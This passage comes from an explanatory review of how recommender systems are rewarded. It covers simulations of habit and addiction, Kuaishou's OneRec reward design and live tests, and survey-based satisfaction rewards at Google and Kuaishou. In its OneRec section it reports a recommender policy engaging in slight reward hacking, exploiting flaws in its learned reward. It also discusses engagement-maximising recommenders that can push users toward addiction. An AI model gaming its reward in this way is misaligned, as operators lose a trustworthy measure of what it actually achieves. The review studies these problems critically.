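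The drawback is that the agent can't change course in the middle of a block. Let A be the best option's advantage at a single step, and let L be the most that the value of any option can change from one step to the next. If A is at least 2kL, the advantage after aggregation is at least

A(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − 2L(γ + 2γ² + … + kγᵏ) − 2kL/(1 − γ).

The first term adds up the advantage over k steps. The second allows for the advantage shrinking as the user's state changes, and the third is the largest possible loss from being unable to switch. With k at 5, γ at 0.95 and L at 0.01, an advantage of 1 becomes at least 2.3. But if the original advantage is below about 0.64, the guaranteed advantage is smaller than the original. The theorem therefore gives the weakest guarantee for close decisions, which most need help, unless satisfaction changes so slowly that L is almost zero. Because the theorem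 assumes the worst case at every step, the actual gains can be larger.

The second remedy subtracts a fictitious penalty, T, from the reward whenever the agent changes from one kind of item to the other. The agent then repeats its last choice until the expected benefit of switching exceeds T. This is more flexible than the first remedy because, if a rare event briefly makes kale much more valuable, the agent can switch immediately instead of waiting for the end of a block.

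Mladenov and colleagues tested both remedies with increasing noise in the satisfaction signal. For each setting, they trained ten Q-learning policies on 30,000 random recommendations and measured the policies' returns on new simulated runs. Repeating each choice three or five times nearly doubled performance at best, with the largest gain at a γ of 0.99. In *RECSIM*, Ie and colleagues describe the policies that repeat choices as almost identical in quality to policies trained with satisfaction fully visible. The switching cost, which they set at 1, 2 or 3, gave smaller gains, and policies with too high a cost did worse than those with none.

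Amplification may not explain all of the difference between the remedies. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that aggregation also produced better training data, because the agent explored in blocks. A rough calculation supports this. If the agent picks chocolate or kale at random at every step, the user's satisfaction mostly stays between 0.36 and 0.64. Repeating each random choice five times widens the typical range at the end of a block to about 0.22 to 0.78, so the agent sees much more of what very satisfied and very dissatisfied users do. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training an ordinary agent on data from block exploration.

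A second experiment used items with intermediate levels of kaleness. The agent chose one of five target levels, and the user was more likely to pick items close to the target. The improvement was comparable to that in the first experiment, so the result does not depend on having only two kinds of item.

With both remedies, the agent still maximises engagement. The reported results include returns but not the share of kale or the user's satisfaction. Since the most engaging policy includes a good deal of chocolate, better learning could lead to more kale or less, depending on the agent's earlier mistakes.

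The simulated users also have no individual tastes, so the experiment cannot show an agent giving up quality for a closer personal match. It does show how hard it is to learn that an item with much higher immediate engagement than the others can reduce engagement later, and a close match can also give an item that early lead. The agent knew from the start which items were chocolate and which were kale, an advantage that a real recommender might lack.

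### Users who form habits

The chocolate-and-kale user responds to what she sees, but she never learns or decides to leave. Two later studies, from an overlapping group of researchers, give the user a learning process. They draw on computational models of addiction, in which a person may keep doing something out of habit after it has stopped being worthwhile.

In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) model a user who values each action in two ways. Her habits come from Q-learning on past rewards, and her plans come from an internal model of what each action leads to. She combines them as

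value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habitual value,

where w is the weight on planning. Suppose opening the app has a habitual value of 5 and a planned value of −1, while going for a walk has a value of 2 on both counts. With w at 0.3, opening the app is worth 3.2 and she opens it. With w at 0.7, it is worth 0.8 and she goes for the walk.

The simulated user moves between healthy, neutral and recommender states, and a state for the after-effects of overuse. In the most detailed version, a short visit to the recommender brings her moderate rewards at little risk, but a long one can have serious after-effects. The recommender is a bandit algorithm that chooses among four kinds of content. It earns a reward when she accepts a recommendation, and it gives more weight to her recent responses so that it can follow changes in her behaviour.

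Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied the number of planning updates per step, the complexity of the environment and w. More users found the best policy when planning had more weight, and users with 50 updates per step found it sooner than those with one. The recommender learned which content the user found most rewarding. Bolis and colleagues interpret this as an ability to push the user towards addiction.

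These results depend heavily on the paper's definition of addiction, which covers any user who does not follow the optimal policy, including one who has not finished learning. When users can model their environment accurately, more planning helps them find the optimal policy, so it reduces addiction almost by definition. The reported comparisons also vary the user and the environment, not the recommender's reward, so they don't show how much of the addiction an engagement reward caused.

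Another test made the healthy state invisible to the user by setting the probability of reaching it to zero. Many more users became addicted, and Bolis and colleagues conclude that people with an imperfect understanding of their situation are more vulnerable. However, addiction also increased when w was 0, where users do no planning and a mistake in their internal model should not affect them. The change may have made the healthy state unreachable rather than unnoticed, which would be a different problem.

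*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) does vary the recommender's reward. It starts from the "engagement–utility gap", in which social media use keeps growing while long-term studies find declining life satisfaction. The simulated user again combines habit and planning. A short visit has a 50 per cent chance of turning into a long one, and long visits can lead to harmful after-effects.

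The study compares recommenders built from two kinds of module:

| Module | Earns +1 when | Loses 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| PutIn | The user accepts a recommendation | The user rejects it |
| PutOut | The user avoids content | The user stays for a long time |

The baseline has two PutIn modules, so it optimises only for engagement. A second design has one module of each kind. The third, which Livella and colleagues call paired training, also has one of each, but uses feedback from either module to update both.

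The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. They varied the weight on planning, how fast PutIn learned, and how addictive the content was. For one population most content was addictive, for another most was not, and a third had some of each. They classified each 200-step stretch of behaviour as healthy, addicted, balanced (alternating between social media and healthy activities) or uncertain.

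With the engagement-only baseline, most users in the first population became addicted, and those in the second gradually left the platform. Few users in either population settled into balanced use. Adding a PutOut module made balanced use more common, but many users eventually left, which a company might find hard to accept. Slowing PutIn's learning made the balance more stable. Paired training stabilised it further and substantially reduced addiction across the populations. This method still worked when the number of content types rose from 4 to 16.

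Livella and colleagues write that paired training achieves this without sacrificing engagement. Their paper is a three-page extended abstract and gives no figures for engagement or for the reduction in addiction, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. It also does not measure the gap between engagement and utility that it starts from, because its results classify users' behaviour rather than how well off they are.

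The PutOut module's success also depends on the assumption that long visits lead to harm. The designers built this into the simulation and then penalised the module for long visits, so it had an accurate signal of harm from the start. A real platform can measure the length of a visit just as easily, but the penalty would be the same for a user who spends three hours on a lecture course and one who spends three hours scrolling against her own wishes. To treat them differently, the recommender would need information about what each user thought of that time.

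## OneRec: a production recommender trained on predicted engagement

Researchers who build a simulator can decide how a good video affects its viewers, but a company has to base its reward on its users' behaviour. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has described in unusual detail how it does this for OneRec, its recommender for two feeds with about 400 million daily users. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the main reward is a prediction of how each user will engage with a video. The team also added a penalty for one class of videos of uneven quality, after noticing that OneRec tended to show more of them.

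### Generating a video as three codes

OneRec replaces the usual separate models for retrieving and ranking candidates with a single generative model. This model works much like a language model but produces codes for videos instead of words.

To create the codes, the team converts each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and sample frames into lists of numbers, and trains the conversion so that videos with similar audiences get similar lists. An algorithm sorts the videos into 8,192 clusters. It then sorts the differences between the videos and their cluster centres into another 8,192 clusters, and repeats this step once. Each round of sorting gives a video one code, so every video has three, running from a broad category to fine detail. The volcano lecture from the earlier examples might get one code for science programmes, one for geology and one for footage of eruptions.

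The model takes as input the user's profile, the last 20 videos she watched, 256 videos she responded to well, and a summary of her longer history, which can run to 100,000 videos. It then predicts a video's three codes in order, each given the ones before it. In production, it generates 512 candidate videos this way.

The model first learns to imitate the old recommender from records of what that system showed. The team then adds reinforcement learning so that the model can do more than imitate. Some imitation training continues alongside it, but the team leaves out the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time, so this training also favours watch time.

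*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the recommender that used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. That version increased watch time by 1.6 per cent.

### From predicted behaviours to one score

The reward in the *OneRec Technical Report* is the P-Score, short for preference score. A separate neural network computes it, with one branch for each behaviour, such as clicking, watching for a long time or liking. A final layer combines the branches into a single number p between 0 and 1. Training minimises

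Σ wₖ × [−yₖ log p − (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)],

where yₖ is 1 if the user performed behaviour k and 0 if she did not, and wₖ is the weight that the team gives that behaviour. If the user performs behaviour k with probability qₖ, the value of p that minimises the expected loss is the weighted average

p = Σ wₖqₖ / Σ wₖ.

The team presents the P-Score as a personalised alternative to adding up behaviours with hand-set weights, but the printed formula still uses the same weights for everyone. Two users get different scores for a video only because they are likely to behave differently. The team does not publish the weights or the full list of behaviours.

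Suppose there are three behaviours, with a weight of 2 for a long view and 1 each for a like and a comment. The network gives the volcano lecture a 0.50 probability of a long view, 0.06 of a like and 0.02 of a comment. Its P-Score is then (2 × 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.02)/4 = 0.27.

During training, the model generates 512 videos for each user in a random 1 per cent sample, and the network scores them all. A video's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a group of four videos, the calculation might look like this:

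| Candidate | P-Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Prank video | 0.35 | +1.47 |
| Volcano lecture | 0.27 | +0.29 |
| Cookery clip | 0.21 | −0.59 |
| News clip | 0.17 | −1.18 |

A policy-gradient update then makes the prank's codes much more probable for users like this one, and the lecture's codes slightly more probable. If the group's average score had been above 0.27, the update would have made the lecture's codes less probable.

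The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the video's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing the probability up once this ratio reaches 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2 and the lecture's probability started at 1 per cent, the update would stop pushing it up at 1.2 per cent until the next round. For videos with negative advantages, the team caps the ratio at 1 + ε + 0.1, because very large corrections can make training unstable.

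Expert ratings of 0.8 for the lecture and −0.4 for the prank would not change the update. The reward also covers one recommendation at a time, with no term for what the user watches afterwards, so OneRec is myopic even though it uses reinforcement learning. At most, a predicted follow may serve as a proxy for some future viewing.

Reinforcement learning also had an unwanted side effect. More than half of the code sequences that the model generated no longer corresponded to any video. The team fixed this with a second reward for valid sequences, which raised the valid share to 95 per cent. The full reward has three parts:

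| Reward term | What changes it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| P-Score | Predicted clicks, views, long views, likes and other behaviour | Engagement |
| Format reward | Whether the codes correspond to a real video | Valid output |
| Industrial reward | Whether the video comes from a "viral content farm" | The type of content, but not the quality of the individual video |

### What the live tests could detect

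In some early tests, the team used only the predicted probability of a view as the reward. With 32 candidates per request, the model without reinforcement learning increased watch time by 1.62 per cent over the old system and reduced videos viewed by 4.18 per cent. With reinforcement learning, watch time rose by 3.17 per cent and videos viewed fell by 9.87 per cent. The team says longer watch time does not necessarily mean a high-quality recommendation.

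In another test, the policy learned from its own latest recommendations instead of those of the pre-trained model. The predicted view rate, which served as the reward, rose from 0.2262 to 0.2389, but the gain in time spent on the app rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent. The team attributes this to slight reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. Training on the P-Score instead increased watch time, time on the app and the number of videos viewed, each by less than 1 per cent.

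The main test ran for one week on 5 per cent of traffic in each feed. One group of users received the policy's recommendations directly. For another group, the reward model also selected among the videos that the policy generated.

| Change from the old system | Kuaishou, policy alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Kuaishou Lite, policy alone | Kuaishou Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
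| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The policy alone roughly matched the old system on time spent but received fewer likes, follows and comments. Nearly all the increase in time spent came from using predicted engagement again to choose among the candidates.

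Part of that improvement also came from fresher recommendations, because OneRec replaced the old system only on requests that the old system would have answered from a cache of leftover recommendations at busy times. Compared with the old system running without a cache, OneRec with selection increased time on the app by 0.20 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.55 per cent on Kuaishou Lite, but likes on Kuaishou Lite fell by 1.71 per cent. After the tests, Kuaishou expanded OneRec to about a quarter of all requests.

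None of the reported metrics measures what experts or users thought of the videos, although Kuaishou also runs satisfaction questionnaires. Seven-day lifetime, which measures whether users keep coming back, is the metric most likely to reveal a fall in quality. It rose by 0.05 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.08 per cent on Kuaishou Lite, and the team counts a change of 0.01 per cent as statistically significant. It should have fallen if OneRec had filled the feeds with videos that drove people away within days. But one week is too short to detect the kind of slow loss seen in the chocolate-and-kale simulation, and some poor videos never drive anyone away. A viewer who believes the juice-diet video may like it, save it and forward it to a diabetic friend, which would improve three of the metrics.

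### A penalty for content farms

The clearest evidence of a quality problem is that OneRec, without suitable filters on its output, showed significantly more videos from what the team calls viral content farms. These farms make up a significant part of Kuaishou's creators and mostly repurpose and clip existing videos, with inconsistent quality. The *OneRec Technical Report* does not give the size of the increase or make clear whether the old system had such filters in the comparison. Some of the increase may therefore be due to missing filters rather than the reward. Still, the P-Score did not penalise a farm's videos if users were likely to watch them.

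As a remedy, the team sets a target share, f, for these videos. When their share exceeds f, the system multiplies their P-Scores by a factor α between 0 and 1. Suppose the prank video in the example comes from a farm and α is 0.7. Its score drops from 0.35 to 0.245, below the lecture's 0.27. The lecture's advantage rises from +0.29 to +1.23, and the prank's falls from +1.47 to +0.56. The update still makes the prank more probable, but by less. α would have to be below about 0.62 to make it less probable.

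The penalty reduced the exposure of farm videos by 9.59 per cent. The team reports that watch time and time on the app remained stable, but gives no figures for either. If the reduction is relative and farm videos had 20 per cent of exposure before, they would still have about 18 per cent.

If engagement did hold steady, the model must have replaced the farm videos with others that were about as engaging. The policy may therefore have promoted farm videos because a video's source did not affect its reward, not because engagement depended on them. Cutting more of them might have reduced engagement. The team does not publish f or α, so we can't tell how strong the penalty was.

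The paper also doesn't explain how OneRec identifies content-farm videos. This matters because the penalty applies to the whole class, so a careful compilation gets the same α as a careless one, and a misleading original video gets no penalty.

### Correcting watch time for length

The second version replaced the P-Score with a reward based on what users did with videos recommended to them. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for the change: computing limits had restricted the reward model to a small sample of users, and a policy could learn to exploit the model's errors.

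Play time was the most plentiful signal, but raw play time favours long videos. If a user stops watching a ten-minute video after 60 seconds, then watches 38 seconds of a 40-second clip, the abandoned video gets the higher reward.

The correction compares each video with others of similar length in the same user's history, using length groups that widen exponentially. If each group's minimum length is twice the previous group's, videos of 32 to 63 seconds form one group and those of 512 to 1,023 seconds another. A video's score is the share of past videos in its group that the user played for no longer than they played this one. If she had played three of ten comparable long videos for a minute or less, the abandoned video scores 0.3. If she had played eight of ten comparable clips for 38 seconds or less, the clip scores 0.8.

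Videos with scores in roughly the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1. Any video that the user marks with "dislike" or similar negative feedback gets −1, and the rest get 0. The clip gets +1 if its score of 0.8 is in the top quarter.

The corrected signal removes the unfair benefit of length, but it still measures play time, relative to the user's own habits. The team describes it as reflecting content quality rather than mere duration. The juice-diet video would probably get a top score, and the viewer's poor survey rating would not affect the reward unless she also pressed "dislike".

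The team also trained the second version's model with each reward and compared both results with the first version of OneRec. On Kuaishou, training with the reward model increased likes by 6.6 per cent, comments by 15.5 per cent and time on the app by 0.27 per cent. With the play-time reward, the increases were 2.4, 0.9 and 0.30 per cent. This comparison comes close to testing one algorithm with different rewards, which the FEBR study did not do. However, the training videos also differed, because the reward-model policy learned from videos it had generated for scoring and the play-time policy learned from videos that users had seen. The metrics again covered only engagement.

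### New videos lose their audience

The second version's main live test again ran on 5 per cent of traffic for one week, and the model again handled only part of that group's requests. It increased time on the app by a further 0.467 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.741 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. In a separate test, it handled every request from 1 per cent of traffic. For that test, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* includes two metrics missing from the main results.

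| Change from the first version | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | +0.405% | +0.958% |
| Likes | +15.0% | +12.8% |
| Comments | +29.2% | +17.0% |
| Views of cold-start videos | −44.7% | −36.7% |
| Cluster density | +11.7% | +7.9% |

Cold-start videos are new videos for which the system has little user behaviour to learn from. The team does not define cluster density, but the term suggests that recommendations became concentrated in groups of similar videos. The team calls both trends concerning. It had claimed that the first version improved cold start, but gave no figures.

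These losses may come from the new model, from its reward, or from letting OneRec handle every request. They do not show that quality fell, since new videos can be good or bad. But a good new video needs viewers before it can get the likes and long views that would lead to more recommendations. If new videos lose 40 per cent of their views, creators also have less reason to put effort into them.

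### Rewards in the newest versions

Later models write out reasoning about the user before recommending a video. *OneRec-Think* (2026) introduces a reward under which several recommendations can be right for the same user, and reports a 0.159 per cent increase in time spent on the app.

The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) uses a product of two terms. The first is 1 if the model recommends an item from the user's recorded positive interactions and 0 if it does not. The second rewards variety among the K recommendations that follow from one piece of reasoning:

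(number of different first codes − 1)/(K − 1).

If five recommendations span three broad categories, each correct one earns 2/4 = 0.5. If all five are in the same category, even a correct one earns nothing. This reward depends partly on what the items are about, and it might counteract some of the crowding. But it doesn't favour the better of two videos in the same category unless the user's recorded behaviour already favours that video.

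All of these live results come from Kuaishou's own teams, which chose the metrics and had access to the traffic. Other papers compare methods offline. *ReCast* (2026) tests a different training method for an open version of OneRec and finds that the model's first recommendation is correct 9.1 to 36.6 per cent more often, depending on the task. *From a Static Multi-Level Small Semantic Codebook to a Dynamic Single-Level Large* (2026) trains small versions of both OneRec models on KuaiRec, a dataset of behaviour on Kuaishou. The smallest version of the first model recovered about 11 to 12 per cent of the target videos in its first ten recommendations. These comparisons test how well a model predicts recorded choices, so a model that accurately predicted a taste for content-farm clips would score well.

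## Satisfaction surveys in the reward at YouTube and Kuaishou

OneRec's reward depends mostly on what people do with a video, so watching to the end raises the video's reward even if the viewer then feels misled. Google and Kuaishou have each tried to correct this by asking some viewers whether a video satisfied them and training a recommender on the answers. Google added predicted survey answers to the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender. Kuaishou's method, EASQ, uses a loss from preference optimisation to train an ordinary ranking model, which doesn't plan ahead. Both companies reported small gains in satisfaction in live tests, but viewers can be satisfied with a video that misinforms them.

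### Why the developers ask users

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube describes surveys as a response to the failures of earlier signals. By 2011 it had learned that people click on videos they don't want. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might open several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding the highlights. YouTube added watch time to the recommender in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer, and YouTube checks the model's predictions against answers held back from training.

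YouTube also has a commercial reason to measure satisfaction. Arab News reported that two YouTube engineers, Jim McFadden and Cristos Goodrow, said they wanted to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. Mozilla disputes that satisfaction now takes priority, arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube's explanation doesn't give the weights of the different signals, so outsiders can't use it to settle the question.

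In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed account of a survey-based reward. They work at Google and don't name the platform, but they extend the REINFORCE recommender that Chen and colleagues ran at YouTube. They prefer surveys to likes and dismissals because most users never press those buttons, whereas the surveys go to all users uniformly.

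Across more than two million interactions that had survey answers, items with higher ratings had a higher median completion ratio, which is the share of the item that the user watched or read. Yet users with the same completion ratio gave quite different ratings. Surveys therefore contain information that the completion ratio misses.

### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Users answer only about 2 per cent of Google's surveys, and thousands of engagement records accumulate for each answer. Including satisfaction in the reward only where an answer existed would change almost nothing, so Christakopoulou and colleagues added a second network, which predicts the probability that the user would have given each item four or five stars.

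The predictor and the recommender share their lower layers, which summarise the user's history and describe the items. Survey answers train the predictor's upper layers but can't change the shared ones, so a small number of answers can't disrupt the recommender. But the predictor has to use descriptions learned for the recommender's task. If two videos attract the same people for the same length of time, their descriptions may be almost identical, which would make it hard to predict different ratings for them even if viewers rate them very differently.

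The reward multiplies engagement by a function of the predicted probability of satisfaction, p:

reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

In live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both. Suppose a user watches one video for 6 minutes with p at 0.9, and another for 10 minutes with p at 0.6. Simple multiplication gives rewards of 5.4 and 6, so the less satisfying video gets the higher reward, whereas the cut-off reduces its reward to zero.

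The paper is unclear about how satisfaction affects credit for later viewing. The text combines satisfaction with the immediate reward, but the formula applies it to a term that elsewhere stands for the whole discounted return. If an unsatisfying video leads the user to an excellent one, the first video gets some credit for the second under the text's version but none under the formula's.

Most survey answers are favourable, so a predictor could score well by labelling every item satisfying. To prevent this, the team gave unfavourable answers extra weight in training (three or five times the normal weight worked best), then adjusted the predictions to match the actual share of favourable answers. The recommender trained on engagement alone until the predictor was ready.

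### A month of live testing

Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the new reward for over a month. Their agent was one of several components that proposed candidates, and a separate ranker chose what users saw. The control group had the same type of agent with an engagement-only reward, so the result is better evidence about the reward's effect than the FEBR comparison is.

| Measure | Change from the engagement-only reward |
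|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement (partly predicted) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement (partly predicted) | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The team's main measures were satisfied and unsatisfying engagement, and both changes were statistically significant. There were too few survey answers to measure satisfaction directly, so a separate model predicted it. This model's design and inputs differed from those of the model in the reward, but both predicted survey answers, so they could share mistakes. The team found that predicting whether a user was satisfied worked better than predicting the exact rating, and suspected that this was because the first method was closer to how the measuring model was trained. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from agreement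 between the two models.

The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because the predictor was not trained on them. They suggest that people slightly preferred the new recommendations.

The paper doesn't report total engagement. If satisfied and unsatisfying engagement make up the total, the total rose only if more than about 80 per cent of it was satisfied to begin with. At 90 per cent, the reported changes imply a rise of about 0.11 per cent, and at 70 per cent, a fall of about 0.12 per cent. A later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives the same live results.

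### How EASQ protects rare answers

Kuaishou has an even greater shortage of survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small questionnaire at the bottom of the screen that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can choose "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without stopping the video. The questionnaire appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and users answer it less than 2 per cent of the time. Every view produces a record of the user's behaviour, but a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

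EASQ gives survey answers some parameters of their own. If one set of parameters learned equally from every record, behavioural records would determine almost every update because they far outnumber the answers. Giving each answer thousands of times more weight would fix that, but a few careless answers could then disturb the whole model.

The main model converts the features x of a user and a video into a representation h = W₀x, where W₀ is a large matrix. EASQ adds a second representation, BAx, where A and B are much smaller matrices. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is common in language models. If W₀ were a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it would contain a million numbers, while A and B, with an inner dimension of 8, would contain 16,000 in total.

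The model then splits into two branches, each with its own upper layers.

| Branch | Input | Learns from | Can change | Reads but can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | W₀x + BAx | Behaviour | W₀ | A and B |
| Survey | W₀x + BAx | Questionnaire answers | A and B | W₀ |

Each branch is trained on pairs of videos to give the preferred one a higher score. The user's behaviour determines which video is preferred in the ranking branch, and her survey answers determine it in the survey branch. The ranking branch can't alter A and B, so watch-time data can't overwrite them, however much of it there is.

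Only the ranking branch chooses what users see, and so far nothing makes it act on the survey information it receives. EASQ therefore adds a loss based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which an earlier version of OneRec also used. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the ranking branch's scores for a satisfying and a less satisfying video, and s⁺ and s⁻ the survey branch's scores for the same videos. The loss is

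−log σ(0.1 × [log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Standard DPO compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen older copy, which prevents it from drifting too far. Kuaishou's model learns continuously, and a frozen copy would soon be out of date, so EASQ uses the survey branch for comparison instead.

Suppose a user was satisfied with the volcano lecture and dissatisfied with the prank video. The ranking branch scores them 0.2 and 0.4, and the survey branch scores them 0.6 and 0.3. The difference in brackets is −1.39 and the loss is 0.765. The update raises the lecture's score relative to the prank's, in proportion to 1 − σ(−0.139), which is 0.535. If the two branches had the same scores, this factor would be 0.5. With a multiplier as small as 0.1, the comparison between the branches hardly affects the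 update in this example, and the loss mainly trains the ranking branch to put the satisfying video first.

This loss can also change W₀, so the two kinds of data are not fully separate. The team sets a weight that controls the loss's influence. In offline tests, raising this weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model learning less from behaviour.

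Google describes training its predictor and recommender together on data less than a day old. This does not match the criticism by Li and colleagues that earlier methods, including Google's, rely on auxiliary models trained offline. A more important difference is that EASQ's survey branch can learn its own features in A and B, whereas Google's predictor has to use the recommender's.

### EASQ's results

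The offline tests measured how well each method ranked videos that users had judged in questionnaires. The table shows the top-position hit ratio, which is how often a method ranks a preferred video first. EMER is Kuaishou's earlier ranking model, trained here with questionnaire answers added. SAQRec fills in missing answers and tries to correct for who responds. The team rebuilt Google's predictor and SAQRec on top of EMER.

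| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| EMER with questionnaire answers | 0.4375 | 0.4699 |
| Google's satisfaction predictor | 0.4459 | 0.4487 |
| SAQRec | 0.4688 | 0.4807 |
| EASQ | 0.4773 | 0.5111 |

EASQ also came first on nearly every other measure, beating the strongest rival by an average of about 2.9 per cent in one setting and 3.4 per cent in the other. According to the text, questionnaire answers improved EMER, but the results table doesn't include EMER without them, so we can't see how much the answers contributed.

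The test may also have been very small. The description of the data gives no sample size, but in the first setting all the hit ratios for EMER and SAQRec are multiples of 1/32, rounded to four decimal places, as they would be if each were calculated from 32 cases. SAQRec and EASQ would then differ by less than one case at the top position. EASQ's figures do not follow this pattern, so the number of cases remains uncertain.

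The live test lasted seven days in two settings, on 5.1 per cent of the main traffic.

| Change from the production model | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time on the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
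| Seven-day lifetime | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, so using survey answers did not reduce watch time on Kuaishou that week. The answers may have helped the model find videos that people wanted but that their past behaviour did not reveal. But EASQ also added layers to the model, which might have improved its predictions of behaviour even if the answers had been useless. A third group of users, served by the same network trained on shuffled answers, would help distinguish between these explanations. The offline tests removed LoRA, the multiple expert networks and the DPO loss one at a time, but no test removed only the answers.

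### Who answers the survey

Both methods use survey answers from a small group to estimate how satisfied everyone else is. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that people were more likely to answer Google's survey about items that satisfied them.

Suppose 100,000 viewers of a video receive a survey, and 70 per cent of them are satisfied. If satisfied viewers answer 3 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent, Google gets 2,100 favourable answers and 300 unfavourable ones, so the video appears to satisfy 87.5 per cent of its viewers. The reward with the 0.75 cut-off would then credit the video with most of its watch time, although its true satisfaction rate would earn it nothing.

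The 2020 paper tries to correct for this by predicting each person's probability of answering and dividing the weight of their answer by it. In the example, each favourable answer would count for 33 people and each unfavourable one for 100, which restores the true 70 per cent. However, the model has to predict these probabilities from features of the user, the item and the context. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look the same on those features, the model gives them all a response probability of 2.4 per cent, and the estimate stays at 87.5 per cent. The correction did reduce unsatisfying engagement in a live test, so the features must capture some of the difference between the two groups.

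The paper on the survey-based reward does not describe using this correction. The team gives extra weight to unfavourable answers, but this does not solve the problem, because the team then adjusts the predictions to match the recorded answers, which over-represent satisfied users.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't remove the bias from a live test either, because answering remains optional. The bias cancels out only if the same kinds of people answer in both groups. In the EASQ test, a measure that appears to be the share of questionnaires with a positive or negative answer rose by about 1.6 per cent. Suppose that answers were originally 60 per cent "Satisfied" and 40 per cent "Dissatisfied", and that all the additional answers came from satisfied viewers. The satisfied share would rise by 1.05 per cent and the dissatisfied share would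 fall by 1.57 per cent, without anyone liking the videos more. If the reported changes are changes in these shares, they are all smaller than that. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a change in who responds could account for the whole improvement.

Kuaishou also shows the questionnaire only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses people who swipe away at once. It may also appear too early in a long video. The viewer who later gave the juice-diet video two stars would still have been expecting the recipe after seven seconds.

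### How much the answers add to behaviour

Li and colleagues validate their questionnaire by comparing it with engagement. Users engaged more than their own average with videos they marked "Satisfied" and less with those they marked "Dissatisfied". This is good evidence that people don't answer at random. But the model already has far more data on behaviour, so the questionnaire is useful only when an answer differs from what behaviour suggests, such as when someone watches to the end and then presses "Dissatisfied". Li and colleagues do not report how common such answers are or test whether they predict anything else, such as later regret.

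Google found that ratings differ widely at the same completion ratio, which is better evidence that surveys add information. But its satisfaction predictor also relies on engagement. Although time spent predicted satisfaction less well than the item's identity did, using it alongside the item and its creator improved the predictions considerably. The live version appears to have included time spent. If so, watch time can count twice. If a user watches for 4 minutes and the prediction is 0.7, the reward is zero. If she watches for 8 minutes and this raises the prediction to 0.8, the reward is 6.4.

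A reward described as human preference can also consist entirely of engagement. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), also developed with Kuaishou, trains a reinforcement-learning recommender on "human preferences". To produce these, a person or a program compares two histories of app use and chooses the one in which the user becomes more active. Users are not asked whether they are glad to be more active.

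### An enjoyable video that is wrong

If the makers of the juice-diet video added the missing recipe, viewers would get what the title promised and enjoy the video, but the claim that the diet cures diabetes would still be false. The table uses Google's reward, with the 0.75 cut-off, to compare both versions with a doctor's short correction.

| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Engagement-only reward | Reward with satisfaction | Expert rating for accuracy |
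|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice diet without recipe | 11 | 0.3 | 11 | 0 | −1 |
| Juice diet with recipe | 11 | 0.9 | 11 | 9.9 | −1 |
| Doctor's correction | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |

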